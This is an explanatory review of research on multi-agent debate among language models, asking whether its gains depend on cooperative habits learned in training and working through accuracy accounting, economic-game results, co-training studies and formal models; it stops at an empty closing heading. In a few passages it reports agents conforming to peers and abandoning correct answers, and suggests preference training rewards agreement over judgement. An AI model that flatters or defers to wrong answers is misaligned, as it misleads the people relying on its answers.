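# Does multi-agent debate depend on language models already being cooperative?

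## Multi-agent debate and the claim that it relies on cooperation learned earlier

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting better answers from language models. Several agents, which can be copies of one model or different models, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Most debate systems use released models without modifying them and steer them with prompts.

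One objection to multi-agent debate is that, because nobody trained these models to work with one another, any benefit must depend on collaborative habits from their earlier training. A model without those habits might then gain nothing from debate. Whether debate does depend on them is still unsettled.

### The debate procedure

Later studies copy or compare against the version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then sends each agent a message containing the other agents' replies, including their reasoning, and asks it to use them as additional information in an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common final answer becomes the group's answer. Their released code counts the independent answers as round one, so a "two-round" debate contains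 only one revision. If three agents end with three different answers, the code keeps the first agent's.

The code gives each agent the others' replies in a user message, so the agents never address one another directly. No agent gains or loses anything from the group's result. An agent can therefore take part in a debate just by doing what a user asks.

This kind of debate takes place among peers, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) notes that some researchers call it multi-agent deliberation. In an older sense of "debate", from a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, opponents argue in front of a judge, who decides between them.

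In one worked example from Du and colleagues, two agents debate a math problem over three rounds. They have to work out how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

- **Round 1.** Agent 2 solves it at once: 140 rubies, 280 emeralds, 595 gems. Agent 1 treats the number of rubies as unknown, subtracts the 35 in the wrong place, tries a few values and settles on 225.
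- **Round 2.** Agent 1 now accepts that there are 140 rubies, but takes 35 off the emeralds (245 instead of 280) and arrives at 560. Agent 2 has read the wrong solution and stays at 595.
- **Round 3.** Agent 1 drops its own calculation and adopts 595.

Agent 1 has made a correction. The correction rate of a debate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after it.

Debate can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In another of their transcripts, a woman says 48 people attended a concert, which overstates the true number by 20%. Agent 1 correctly answers 40, since 40 plus 20% of 40 is 48. Agent 2 takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. After reading this, agent 1 objects that agent 2's method is mistaken, but then does the same calculation and changes its answer to 38.4. The corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after debate. The agents' average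 accuracy rises only if corrections outnumber corruptions.

### The first results

The main alternative to debate is majority voting, which collects several independent answers and takes the most common one. Du and colleagues compared the two methods on an early-2023 version of ChatGPT, with three agents and two rounds of debate. They used 100 arithmetic expressions (such as 12+15×21+0−3×27) and 100 grade-school word problems.

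| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent, asked to check its answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

These early scores launched the method, but they are a little less impressive on closer inspection. Three agents debating for two rounds produce six answers per question. In the conference version of the paper, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the majority vote the same number and reported that it scored 75.0% on arithmetic. Debate's lead was therefore about seven points, down from almost thirteen in the 2023 version. In grade-school maths the lead was four points, with a standard error of nearly four points on each score, so chance could explain it. Debate also beat the vote on two further samples of these problems, by five and eight points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

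The agents seem to have done more than take a majority vote. On 8+14×15+20−3×26, three agents first answered 236, −214 and 210, and after reading one another's responses all three gave the correct answer, 160. A vote could not have produced that answer because none of them had proposed it. However, the five-point gain from asking one agent to check its arithmetic suggests that a second attempt can also fix mistakes without help from peers.

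A better clue comes from a variant in which each agent saw only the others' final answers, not their reasoning. Arithmetic accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it fell from 71.1% to 63.0%, about the level of a single agent (63.9%). The samples are again small, but the drops are consistent with agents using one another's reasoning.

### How a released model comes about

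If off-the-shelf models do habitually use one another's reasons, they learned to do so at some stage of training. In the first stage, a network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The saved model, called a base checkpoint, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, says, "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) likewise describes base models as treating an instruction as text to complete.

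Instruction tuning turns this predictor into an assistant that follows requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample instructions. Developers then ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and then scores the language model's answers. Other methods use less compute by skipping the reward model and training the language model directly on the comparisons.

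Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a maths or coding problem and earns a reward if its answer is correct or its code passes the tests.

A model could pick up a cooperative habit at any of these stages of training. A base model's training text includes many people answering, correcting and conceding to one another. The sample responses in fine-tuning are helpful and usually polite. People who compare answers may favour the one that agrees with them, which would reward agreement more than judgement. Training on checkable tasks is the least obvious source, since the model normally works alone and gets no reward for improving a partner's answer.

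Researchers have begun to compare checkpoints from different stages of training, though in economic games rather than in debate. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of each checkpoint from seven model families play one another for 200 rounds. In one of the games, each player either keeps a unit of money or pays it into a pool, which grows and then pays out equally to everybody. Each player has an incentive to free-ride by keeping its own unit and still taking a share of what others paid in.

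When the players could see the last forty rounds, base checkpoints paid in 57% to 60% of the time, depending on the payoffs. The range fell to 34% to 43% after supervised fine-tuning, and was 31% to 42% after further preference or reward training. Across all six games with a yes-or-no choice, both kinds of later checkpoint cooperated less on average than the base. These results count against the assumption that models become cooperative through instruction tuning. It is less clear that the base checkpoints were generous, because in a game where players pay to benefit others, they paid 53% to 54% of the time whatever the payoffs, which is close to chance.

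Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, also trace a tendency to cooperate back to text prediction. They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and measured which move the model Llama-3-8B favoured at each layer. The base version ended almost entirely on "Cooperate". The instruction-tuned version leaned towards "Defect" through the first three quarters of its layers, swung strongly towards "Cooperate" in the late ones, and returned to "Defect" at the last. The effect disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", so it may only be a pull towards a pleasant word.

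Released models also differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them and found cooperation rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6), so calling a model "off-the-shelf" does not indicate how cooperative it is.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to debate. A player who cooperates in these games gives something up, while an agent in the procedure of Du and colleagues gives up nothing by showing its reasoning. A model that defects whenever it gains by doing so could still debate well.

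### The critique and its wording

Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this objection in *ACC-Collab*. They write that most work on dialogue between models treats collaboration as emergent rather than as something to be learned, so current systems "rely on collaborative behaviors to have been sufficiently trained into off-the-shelf models". Their remedy is co-training, which means training two or more models together on the outcome of their discussion. They use one model that answers and another that criticises.

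Estornell and colleagues concede that "in some cases" the emergent behaviours "are sufficient", and they acknowledge that some earlier studies found language models naturally collaborative while others found the ability quite limited. They ask whether training can improve on the ability models already have. A positive answer would show that more collaborative skill helps, but not that debate fails without the skill ordinary models bring to it. Estornell and colleagues do not make that considerably stronger claim.

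In *MAPoRL*, a second co-training study, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier work more harshly. They describe it as prompting models and "relying on their innate capability for collaboration", which may not improve performance at all. They think a language model can simulate the steps of a collaboration without being good at it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) similarly admits that its own debate system uses prompting to draw out collaboration from models whose training mostly rewarded solo work.

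Park and colleagues presumably use "innate" to mean whatever ability a model has before anyone trains it to collaborate. The word is odd, since a network has no abilities before training. A more neutral term is "collaborative disposition", meaning a tendency to share useful information, weigh a partner's reasons and revise one's own view when those reasons are better.

This differs from agreeableness, the tendency to adopt or endorse a partner's answer whether or not it is right. In the gem problem, Agent 2 read a wrong solution and kept its answer of 595, as a good collaborator should. A merely agreeable agent might have switched. In the concert problem, Agent 1 gave up a right answer for one it had just criticised. The distinction matters for the critique because instruction tuning might well make models agreeable, as Du and colleagues suspected in 2023, without giving them much of the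 disposition that debate is supposed to need.

The critique's wording also causes some confusion about which models it concerns. Estornell and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-Instruct as "three different base models". Park and colleagues speak of prompting "pre-trained" models, but their experiments use instruct versions of Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. In both papers, "base" or "pre-trained" means the model before the researchers' own training. All of these models had already been instruction-tuned, so none is a base checkpoint in the strict sense. If they collaborate badly, that is a finding about assistants, and it leaves open whether text prediction alone teaches a model enough to debate, and whether instruction tuning adds to that ability or reduces it.

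Researchers could test this with existing models, because some developers of open models publish a checkpoint from every major stage of training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does so for one recent model. Du and colleagues began to do this in the 2024 version of their paper, where they ran debates with a base Llama model and with its chat version. Copies of the chat version reached agreement more often. But the paper compares only how often the agents agreed, and agents can agree on a wrong answer.

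## What "precondition" could mean and how each meaning could be tested

Someone who calls cooperation a precondition for debate could mean at least four things:

- **Necessity:** debate fails without a collaborative disposition.
- **Sufficiency:** a collaborative disposition is enough to make debate work.
- **Improvement:** training models to collaborate adds to what they can already do.
- **Skill:** what matters is how well a model judges arguments, and its willingness to cooperate counts for little.

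Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others untouched.

### What would support or refute each claim

If the necessity claim is true, a model without a cooperative disposition should gain nothing from reading its peers' answers, however well it solves problems alone. The claim would be false if even one model clearly behaved uncooperatively in other tests but still got more questions right when it debated.

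If a cooperative disposition is sufficient, models that have it should benefit from debate whenever they start with different answers and at least one of them has something useful to offer. The disposition would not be sufficient if agents shared their reasoning, considered one another's points seriously and still became less accurate.

Researchers would test the improvement claim by comparing a model that has practised discussion with a copy that has spent as long working on the same problems alone. If the claim is right, the first model should gain more from debate. Equal gains would mean that practising discussion added no benefit beyond working on the problems alone.

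*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that supports the skill claim. It uses the term "private critique" for an agent's ability to tell reliable reasoning from flawed reasoning after reading its peers' answers, and treats this ability as a main source of debate's gains. If this theory is right, two models that are equally willing to cooperate can get very different results from debate, and a model with no interest in helping its partners could still gain by picking out the good reasoning in their answers. The skill claim would be doubtful if debate worked much better after agents became more willing to cooperate but no better at judging reasoning.

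Disposition and skill overlap somewhat, since an agent cannot revise "when the reasons are better" without some ability to tell which reasons are better. A workable distinction is that disposition means trying to weigh a partner's reasons, and skill means weighing them well.

Most of the available evidence comes from training experiments, which most directly test whether training for collaboration improves debate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Estornell and colleagues report 81.1% accuracy for a debate among untrained Llama-3 models and 88.7% for a team trained to collaborate. Fine-tuning on the task without training for collaboration barely helped, and they conclude that such cases show "the necessity of training to improve collaboration". Such training may be necessary to get from 81% to 89%, but the result doesn't show whether debate depends on a cooperative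 disposition. To support that claim, researchers would have to remove the disposition and see whether the benefit of debate disappears.

### Counting gains and losses

Any gain or loss in an agent's accuracy comes from the correction and corruption rates, together with the accuracy it started from. Let p be the share of first-round answers that are right. The correction rate applies to the remaining 1 − p and the corruption rate to p, so:

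change in accuracy = (1 − p) × correction rate − p × corruption rate

Debate helps only if this is positive, which means that:

correction rate / corruption rate > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds that a first answer is correct. An agent that starts at 70% accuracy needs a correction rate more than 2.33 times as high as its corruption rate. At 90% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than nine times as high.

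In this invented example, a careful agent corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right ones to wrong ones. For a more pliable agent, the rates are 45% and 25%. The last two columns of the table show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| First-round accuracy | Ratio needed | Careful agent | Pliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | +14 | +17 |
| 50% | 1.00 | +10 | +10 |
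| 70% | 2.33 | +2 | −4 |
| 90% | 9.00 | −6 | −18 |

At 70% accuracy, out of every 100 answers, the careful agent changes 9 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The pliable agent changes 13.5 from wrong to right but 17.5 from right to wrong. At 40% accuracy, the pliable agent does better than the careful one because most of the answers it abandons were wrong. So the same readiness to change can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Real agents' rates would vary with accuracy, since a more accurate agent debating copies of itself also has more accurate peers.

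The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the agents' motives. It does show that a small change in accuracy can be the net result of larger changes in both directions. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) applied the same accounting to the majority answer of three copies of a model. In one run of 200 questions with GLM-4.6, debate corrected 5 of the 48 wrong majorities and spoiled 6 of the 152 right ones, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. The correction rate was about 2.6 times the corruption rate, but at 76% accuracy it needed to be about 3.2 times the corruption rate to keep accuracy from falling.

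Li and colleagues also provide some evidence that models can be similarly willing to revise their answers but differ in how well they judge when to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate (0.705 and 0.726), but Llama lost 8.46% of its initially correct majorities and Sonnet only 2.15%. Judgement is a natural explanation, but perhaps not the whole one, because only about half of Llama's opening majorities were correct, so even the correct ones may have been easy to overturn.

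Always keeping the opening majority's answer is no solution either. Li and colleagues calculated that, across 6,925 debates, it would have prevented 251 losses of a correct answer but also 804 corrections.

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for a critic that checks another model's work on data tables. The correction rate is the chance that the critic judges an item correctly, multiplied by the chance that the other model then produces a correct replacement. The corruption rate is the chance that the critic misjudges an item. If, again with invented figures, the critic is right 80% of the time and half of the repairs succeed, the correction rate is 40% and the corruption rate is 20%. Criticism then helps only if fewer than two thirds of the items were right to begin with.

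The fuller formula multiplies both gains and losses by the rate at which the model complies with criticism. More compliance therefore makes the effect of debate larger but cannot turn a loss into a gain, while a better critic can. This fits the skill claim, but partly because the formula assumes that models comply equally with good and bad criticism, which leaves out any judgement a model uses in choosing which criticism to accept. The assumption was close to true for Claude 4 Sonnet, which agreed with 95.3% of the critic's points in the default set-up.

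### A test that would separate the claims

The best test would take a single model family and put four versions of it through the same debates: the base checkpoint, the instruction-tuned model, a version trained to solve reasoning problems alone, and a version trained to debate. The last two should start from the same checkpoint. Each version would answer the same questions in three ways: by majority vote without discussion, by revising alone, and by debating. That makes twelve conditions, and some of the possible results would be informative:

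| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The base checkpoint gains as much from debate as the instruction-tuned model | Debate does not need whatever instruction tuning adds |
| The base checkpoint shows little collaborative disposition and gains nothing, though it follows the format and solves the problems about as well alone | Necessity may be right |
| The instruction-tuned model weighs its peers' reasons but does not gain | Sufficiency is wrong |
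| The solo-trained version gains more than the instruction-tuned model without being more cooperative | Skill matters more than willingness |
| The debate-trained version gains more than the solo-trained one | Improvement is right |

If the base checkpoint succeeded at debate, that would not fully refute the claim that a collaborative disposition is necessary, because the checkpoint might have picked one up from its training text. The test therefore needs to measure disposition separately from debate performance. Otherwise, a model that failed at debate would count as uncooperative by definition.

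Li and colleagues devised a test that could measure whether an agent is a good collaborator. Before any debate, they asked each question eight more times with counterarguments of four strengths, and in half of the cases they added that two other agents agreed with the counterargument. A good collaborator should respond more to the strength of the argument than to the number of its supporters. However, a strong argument can still be wrong, so a fuller measure would also check whether the agent responds differently to sound and unsound arguments.

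Liu and colleagues ran about half of this test. They trained separate versions of the same base checkpoints for solo reasoning and for debate, and compared debate with a majority vote. Their main comparison includes neither an untrained base checkpoint nor an instruction-tuned model, so it provides evidence about improvement and skill but little about necessity.

### Controls

Even with all four versions, a gain could have causes other than collaboration. Six controls would deal with the main ones.

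- **A majority vote at equal compute** rules out the benefit of simply having more answers. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, at least two of them will be right 78.4% of the time. A debate that lifts every agent from 70% to 72% and ends in full agreement therefore does worse than a vote. Many corrections also consist of a lone dissenter joining a majority that was already right, which changes nothing in a vote. The valuable ones overturn a wrong majority. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), these were less common but had the strongest positive link with final accuracy.

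- **Revising alone** rules out the benefit of a second attempt. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) covers questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed. When the agents reconsidered without seeing any peers, only 3,277 of 5,200 answers stayed the same. Parallel conditions showed agents their peers' positions with or without the reasoning, which helps to distinguish conformity from persuasion. Solo revision can even beat debate: on a set of hard maths problems in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the model Ministral solved 33.3% of items only by revising alone and 5.7% only by debating.

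- **First-round accuracy** shows whether training made the agents better at answering before any discussion. The trained model of Estornell and colleagues was already more accurate on BoolQ before it heard from its critic, so part of its final score owes nothing to collaboration. Park and colleagues checked for this and found almost no change on maths problems (60.4% and 61.1% after training, 60.9% before). Better first answers also raise the ratio of corrections to corruptions that debate needs, so researchers should report both rates as well as the final score.

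- **Equal training on the task without discussion** rules out ordinary practice. It is hard to make this exactly equal. Liu and colleagues used the same maths problems for both versions, but the debate-trained one practised on four or eight extra responses per problem, on top of the eight that both produced alone.

- **Swapped partners** show whether agents have learned to collaborate in general or only with each other. Estornell and colleagues did this by pairing each trained model with an untrained partner. Swapping also separates reading from writing. Copies of a base checkpoint that debate one another have to read arguments that a base checkpoint wrote, and those may be poor. If every version read the same saved replies, any difference would come from how it used them.

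- **Unseen tasks** rule out tricks that work only on the training benchmark. Estornell and colleagues trained and tested on separate questions from the same benchmarks, while Park and colleagues also tested models trained on maths on a language task, and the reverse.

### Why base checkpoints are hard to test

The base checkpoint is the most important version to test for the necessity claim, and also the hardest. A model in a debate has to read several replies, treat them as advice and finish with an answer that a program can extract. If a base checkpoint ignores the other models' replies, it may be uncooperative, or it may not have treated the prompt as a request.

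*RedDebate* (2025), a study of whether debate makes answers to harmful requests safer, includes a rare attempt to test debate with a model that hasn't been instruction-tuned. The researchers replaced an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with its base checkpoint and had it debate Mistral and Phi models. The base model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 33.8% in the first round to 43.3% in the second, then fell to 38.8%. The researchers concluded that it behaved as "an isolated responder rather than a collaborative participant".

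This result fits the necessity claim but is weak evidence for it. The researchers report no check on whether the checkpoint could follow the debate format. The checkpoint had also never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it was unlikely to rate a peer's refusal as the better answer.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise the more general problem that a base model's output may not be a genuine attempt at the task. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a wrong answer can be a plausible continuation of a question. A debate in which somebody clings to an error is also plausible text, so a base checkpoint's success in debate would be more informative than its failure.

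Format errors can make a capable model score poorly. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, before the study's fine-tuning, scored 0 out of 200 on a test in which most tasks required a final line beginning with "ANSWER". Spot checks found that its reasoning reached correct answers.

Formatting failures can also make debate look better than it is. When Parmar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro look for errors in tables, debate raised its score from 0.078 to 0.388 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the single agent had scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because a program could not read its output. With stricter format instructions, it reached 0.374 alone, and debate's advantage nearly disappeared. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) notes a similar bias against majority voting, because unreadable answers count as wrong and are most common before discussion starts. A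 base checkpoint could likewise seem to benefit from its peers' reasoning when it had only copied their format.

More tolerant scoring removes part of the problem. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) also counted correct answers in the wrong format, and human raters confirmed 98.1% of the answers this added. In one condition, the model was given the opening of the answer and filled in the rest.

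Another common remedy is to put worked examples in the prompt. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer examples generally raised base models' maths scores. In a test of cooperation, though, if the sample debates show agents weighing objections and conceding gracefully, they teach the behaviour being tested. The examples would have to include agents who hold firm and agents who give way, each for good reasons and bad.

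Researchers could also skip written debate and measure the probability the checkpoint assigns to each candidate answer before and after it reads its peers' replies. This would show whether sound reasoning shifts those probabilities more than unsound reasoning does.

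## What formal models say debate needs

In a formal model of debate, researchers write down simple rules for how agents share answers and change their minds, then work out when discussion helps. Explicit rules make it easier to see what produces a gain, and whether it looks more like goodwill or judgement. Four such models bear on whether debate depends on cooperation. They lead to different conclusions, largely because each assumes something that another is meant to explain.

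### A game in which both agents must contribute

Park and colleagues treat discussion as a multi-turn game between two agents. In each turn, an agent either collaborates by offering a partial or exploratory idea, or acts alone by giving a conventional answer. The exploratory idea may be useful later but is less likely to be right immediately. An agent earns R_col for each turn it collaborates and a larger amount, R_ind, for each turn it acts alone. Once the agents have collaborated enough to reach a threshold, they can combine their ideas, and each then earns R_syn per turn whatever it does. Park and colleagues set R_syn at 1, which represents an almost certainly correct answer.

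In the simplest version there are two turns, and one turn of joint collaboration reaches the threshold. Nobody has a reason to collaborate in the last turn, so only the choice in the first turn matters. Suppose that collaborating earns 0.3 and acting alone earns 0.5. An agent's total over both turns is then:

| | Partner collaborates | Partner acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collaborates | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
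| Agent acts alone | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

If the partner collaborates with probability π, collaborating earns 0.8 + 0.5π on average, so it pays only if π is at least 0.4. The general condition, which Park and colleagues call Observation 1, is:

(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col

The left side is the expected benefit of solving the problem together, and the right side is what the agent gives up by not answering conventionally. An agent that trains with a fixed partner that collaborates 30% of the time will correctly learn to act alone.

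Observation 2 covers two agents that adapt to each other. The game in the table has two stable outcomes, because an agent whose partner never collaborates also does better alone (1.0 against 0.8). To choose between them, Park and colleagues give each agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random and let the bonus shrink towards zero. Their proof shows the pair settling on collaboration if:

R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col

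The printed observation swaps the two rewards on the right-hand side, but the proof has them in the order shown here. The condition means that collaborating must be the better choice when the partner chooses by coin toss. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9, so a joint reward of 1 is enough. If acting alone earned 0.6, the right-hand side would be 1.2, and the agents would work alone even though they would earn slightly more together (1.3 each against 1.2).

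This result is less secure than it looks, because Park and colleagues assume a single equilibrium for each size of bonus, and when the bonus is small there can be two. With a weight of 0.05 on the bonus, it is stable for each agent to collaborate more than 99% of the time, and also for each to collaborate about 2% of the time. Agents that begin by choosing at random and gradually become more deliberate end up collaborating, but agents that begin with a strong habit of working alone may never start collaborating. On this reading, the habits that models bring to joint training could determine its outcome, which is a better argument that earlier cooperation matters than either observation.

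The game also depends on how the threshold is defined. In the text, every collaborative act by either agent counts and the threshold is one, so a single contribution should unlock the reward for both. But the payoffs in the proof require both agents to contribute. If one contribution were enough, a lone collaborator would earn 1.3 and its partner would earn 1.5. An agent should then collaborate only if its partner does so less than 60% of the time, which reverses the lesson and encourages free-riding. Some debates resemble this one-contribution version, such as the gem problem from Du and colleagues, where one agent's correct solution was enough to correct the other.

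A more basic problem with using the game as evidence that debate needs cooperation is that Park and colleagues assume it does, by restricting the game to questions that "inherently require collaboration". They also penalize agents for collaborating, which doesn't happen in an ordinary debate between off-the-shelf models. The game is therefore more informative about training agents together than about prompting them.

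### Why counting opinions changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, drop rewards altogether and model only how beliefs change. One can picture an agent's belief as an urn of balls, each marked with a possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. (Formally, the shares are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws a set of probabilities before drawing its answer.)

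Suppose three identical agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. All three see the same three answers and add the same balls:

| Right answers in round one | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

A discussion can raise or lower belief in the right answer, but the average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is still exactly 60%. Choi and colleagues prove that this belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

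The proof is short. Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer, S the number of balls in its urn and n the number of answers it sees. If its peers are on average as likely to be right as it is, it expects np of those answers to be right. Its new belief is then, on average:

(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

In terms of the earlier accounting, corrections and corruptions exactly cancel out.

The theorem concerns the average agent, and a majority vote can be slightly less accurate after discussion. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time. This falls to 64.2% after one round of discussion, because the agents' answers are now correlated and they are more likely to be wrong together.

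The result requires that an agent's peers be, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent. This is true of identical agents that all see one another's answers. The condition can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and see only their neighbours' answers, although Choi and colleagues expect short debates of this kind to stay close to a martingale. When agents differ in ability, weaker ones tend to improve and stronger ones tend to get worse. The group's pooled belief still stays the same on average if all the agents see one another's answers and all the urns start with the same number of balls.

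A more important assumption is that agents only count answers. A flawless proof and a guess each add one ball. These agents cannot tell good reasoning from bad, so discussion does not make them more accurate. The model is most useful as a baseline for agents that pay attention to one another but do not judge what they read. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses it as a null hypothesis. Debates among copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct stayed close to this baseline. Copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct kept gaining over a vote from round to round, so at least one off-the-shelf model does something more useful than counting answers.

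Choi and colleagues also conclude that "majority vote does essentially all the work", but their supporting theorem is weak for small groups. It shows that a vote among enough agents will almost certainly be right if the right answer is the one agents are most likely to give. For five agents who are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the theorem's small-group version guarantees only that the vote is right at least 9.5% of the time, while the true figure is 68.3%.

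Individual agents can become more accurate by conforming, without using any judgement. If each of the three agents switched to the majority answer, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 64.8%. A rise in the agents' average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they have weighed one another's reasons.

The agents in this model share every answer and give a peer's answer the same weight as their own, yet they gain nothing from debate. Being open to others' views is therefore not enough to make debate useful. The model does not show whether a full collaborative disposition would be enough, since that also includes weighing reasons.

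*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) makes a modest change to debate by letting agents attach a confidence score to their answers. This is enough to raise belief in the right answer on average, if confidence tends to be higher when an answer is right and agents give confident answers more weight. More varied first answers raise the chance of success before the debate begins, but don't change what happens during it.

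### What an agent's own judgement adds

Liu and colleagues extend the urn model by letting agents evaluate their peers' responses. Each agent forms its own view of the responses, called its private critique, and adds m balls divided among the answers to match. It also adds w balls for an answer each time it counts that answer, so w measures how much an answer's popularity influences the agent.

The critique helps if it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's present belief does. The difference, which Liu and colleagues call the critique advantage and write as δ, is:

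δ = (expected critique balls for the right answer) − m × p

Under the same condition that Choi and colleagues use, Theorem 3.4 gives the agent's expected belief after a round:

expected new belief = p + δ / (S + m + wn)

If δ is zero, the model is the martingale again. Suppose that the agents who start at 60% add two critique balls each, that 80% of this weight goes to the right answer on average, and that w is 1. Then δ is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, the denominator is 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, and expected accuracy rises to 64%. If only 60% of the critique weight went to the right answer, expected accuracy would stay at 60%, and if 50% did, it would fall to 58%. The same 80% critique weighting would lower the expected accuracy of an agent that was already right 90% of the time, so debate helps only if an agent's judgement is better than its first answers.

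Deference to the group makes the gain smaller. The agent reaches 63.1% with w at 2, compared with 65.7% with w at 0, where it still reads its peers' arguments but ignores how many peers support each answer. Deference helps an agent only when its peers are more accurate than it is, and hurts when they are less accurate.

The gains also shrink from round to round, because the new balls make up a smaller share of the urn each time. If δ stays at 0.4, the four rounds after the first answers add 4.0, 2.7, 2.0 and 1.6 percentage points. By Lemma 3.5, if the advantage never drops below some positive level, the total gain grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The gain could exceed this minimum if the critique's advantage kept increasing.

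The same equation implies a stricter limit. However long a debate runs, it cannot on average raise an agent's belief in the right answer above the weight that the agent's own critique puts on that answer. If the critique always puts 80% of its weight on the right answer, its advantage shrinks as the agent's belief approaches 80% and disappears at 80%.

Meanwhile the vote at the end becomes less valuable. Agents who read the same material tend to make the same mistakes, and Lemma 3.7 expresses the loss as a smaller effective number of voters:

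effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones. Shrinking gains and rising correlation could together explain why accuracy in some debates peaks early and then falls.

The model therefore supports the skill claim, and goodwill has almost no role in it. But an agent needs its peers to write something worth reading, and the model assumes they will.

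The theory also doesn't explain judgement. The critique advantage is whatever moves an agent's belief towards the right answer, so a positive advantage produces a gain almost by definition. Liu and colleagues measure δ in real debates as the share of answers corrected minus the share corrupted, which is the gain itself. A convincing test would measure judgement separately, for instance by asking an agent to grade its peers' solutions before it revises its own. Similarly, Proposition 3.6, titled "Training increases critique advantage", assumes that training has this effect and works out what would follow, so experiments are still needed to test whether it does.

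### Mistakes that agents share

Judgement is least likely to help when all the agents misunderstand a question in the same way. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) studies this case with a different model. In this model, an agent first infers the idea behind a text, called a latent concept, and then writes a response that expresses it. For a maths problem, the concept might be the method needed to solve it. Each peer's response shifts the agent towards the concepts that would best explain that response.

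The shifts multiply across responses. Suppose an agent working alone favours the right method by four to one, then reads three responses that each seem twice as likely under a wrong method. The odds become 4 to 8, and its belief in the right method falls from 80% to 33%. If the three responses came from copies of one model with the same blind spot, they contain much less independent evidence than the agent assumes.

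Estornell and Liu prove that expected accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more agents share a misconception. They also show that, when the models are identical, each round becomes less likely to change the leading idea as more agents are added. These agents read one another's full responses and take them seriously, which lets them learn from good arguments but can also spread a shared error. The results are therefore stronger evidence than the urn model that cooperation is not enough to make debate work.

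The proofs assume that once an agent has settled on a concept, the question and its peers' words no longer affect what it writes. That is doubtful for calculations, where an agent may copy a single corrected number from a peer. This kind of model can also lead to optimistic conclusions about debate. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues (2025) also treat debate as inference about latent concepts and prove that it beats a majority vote under certain conditions.

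### What incentives do to the evidence

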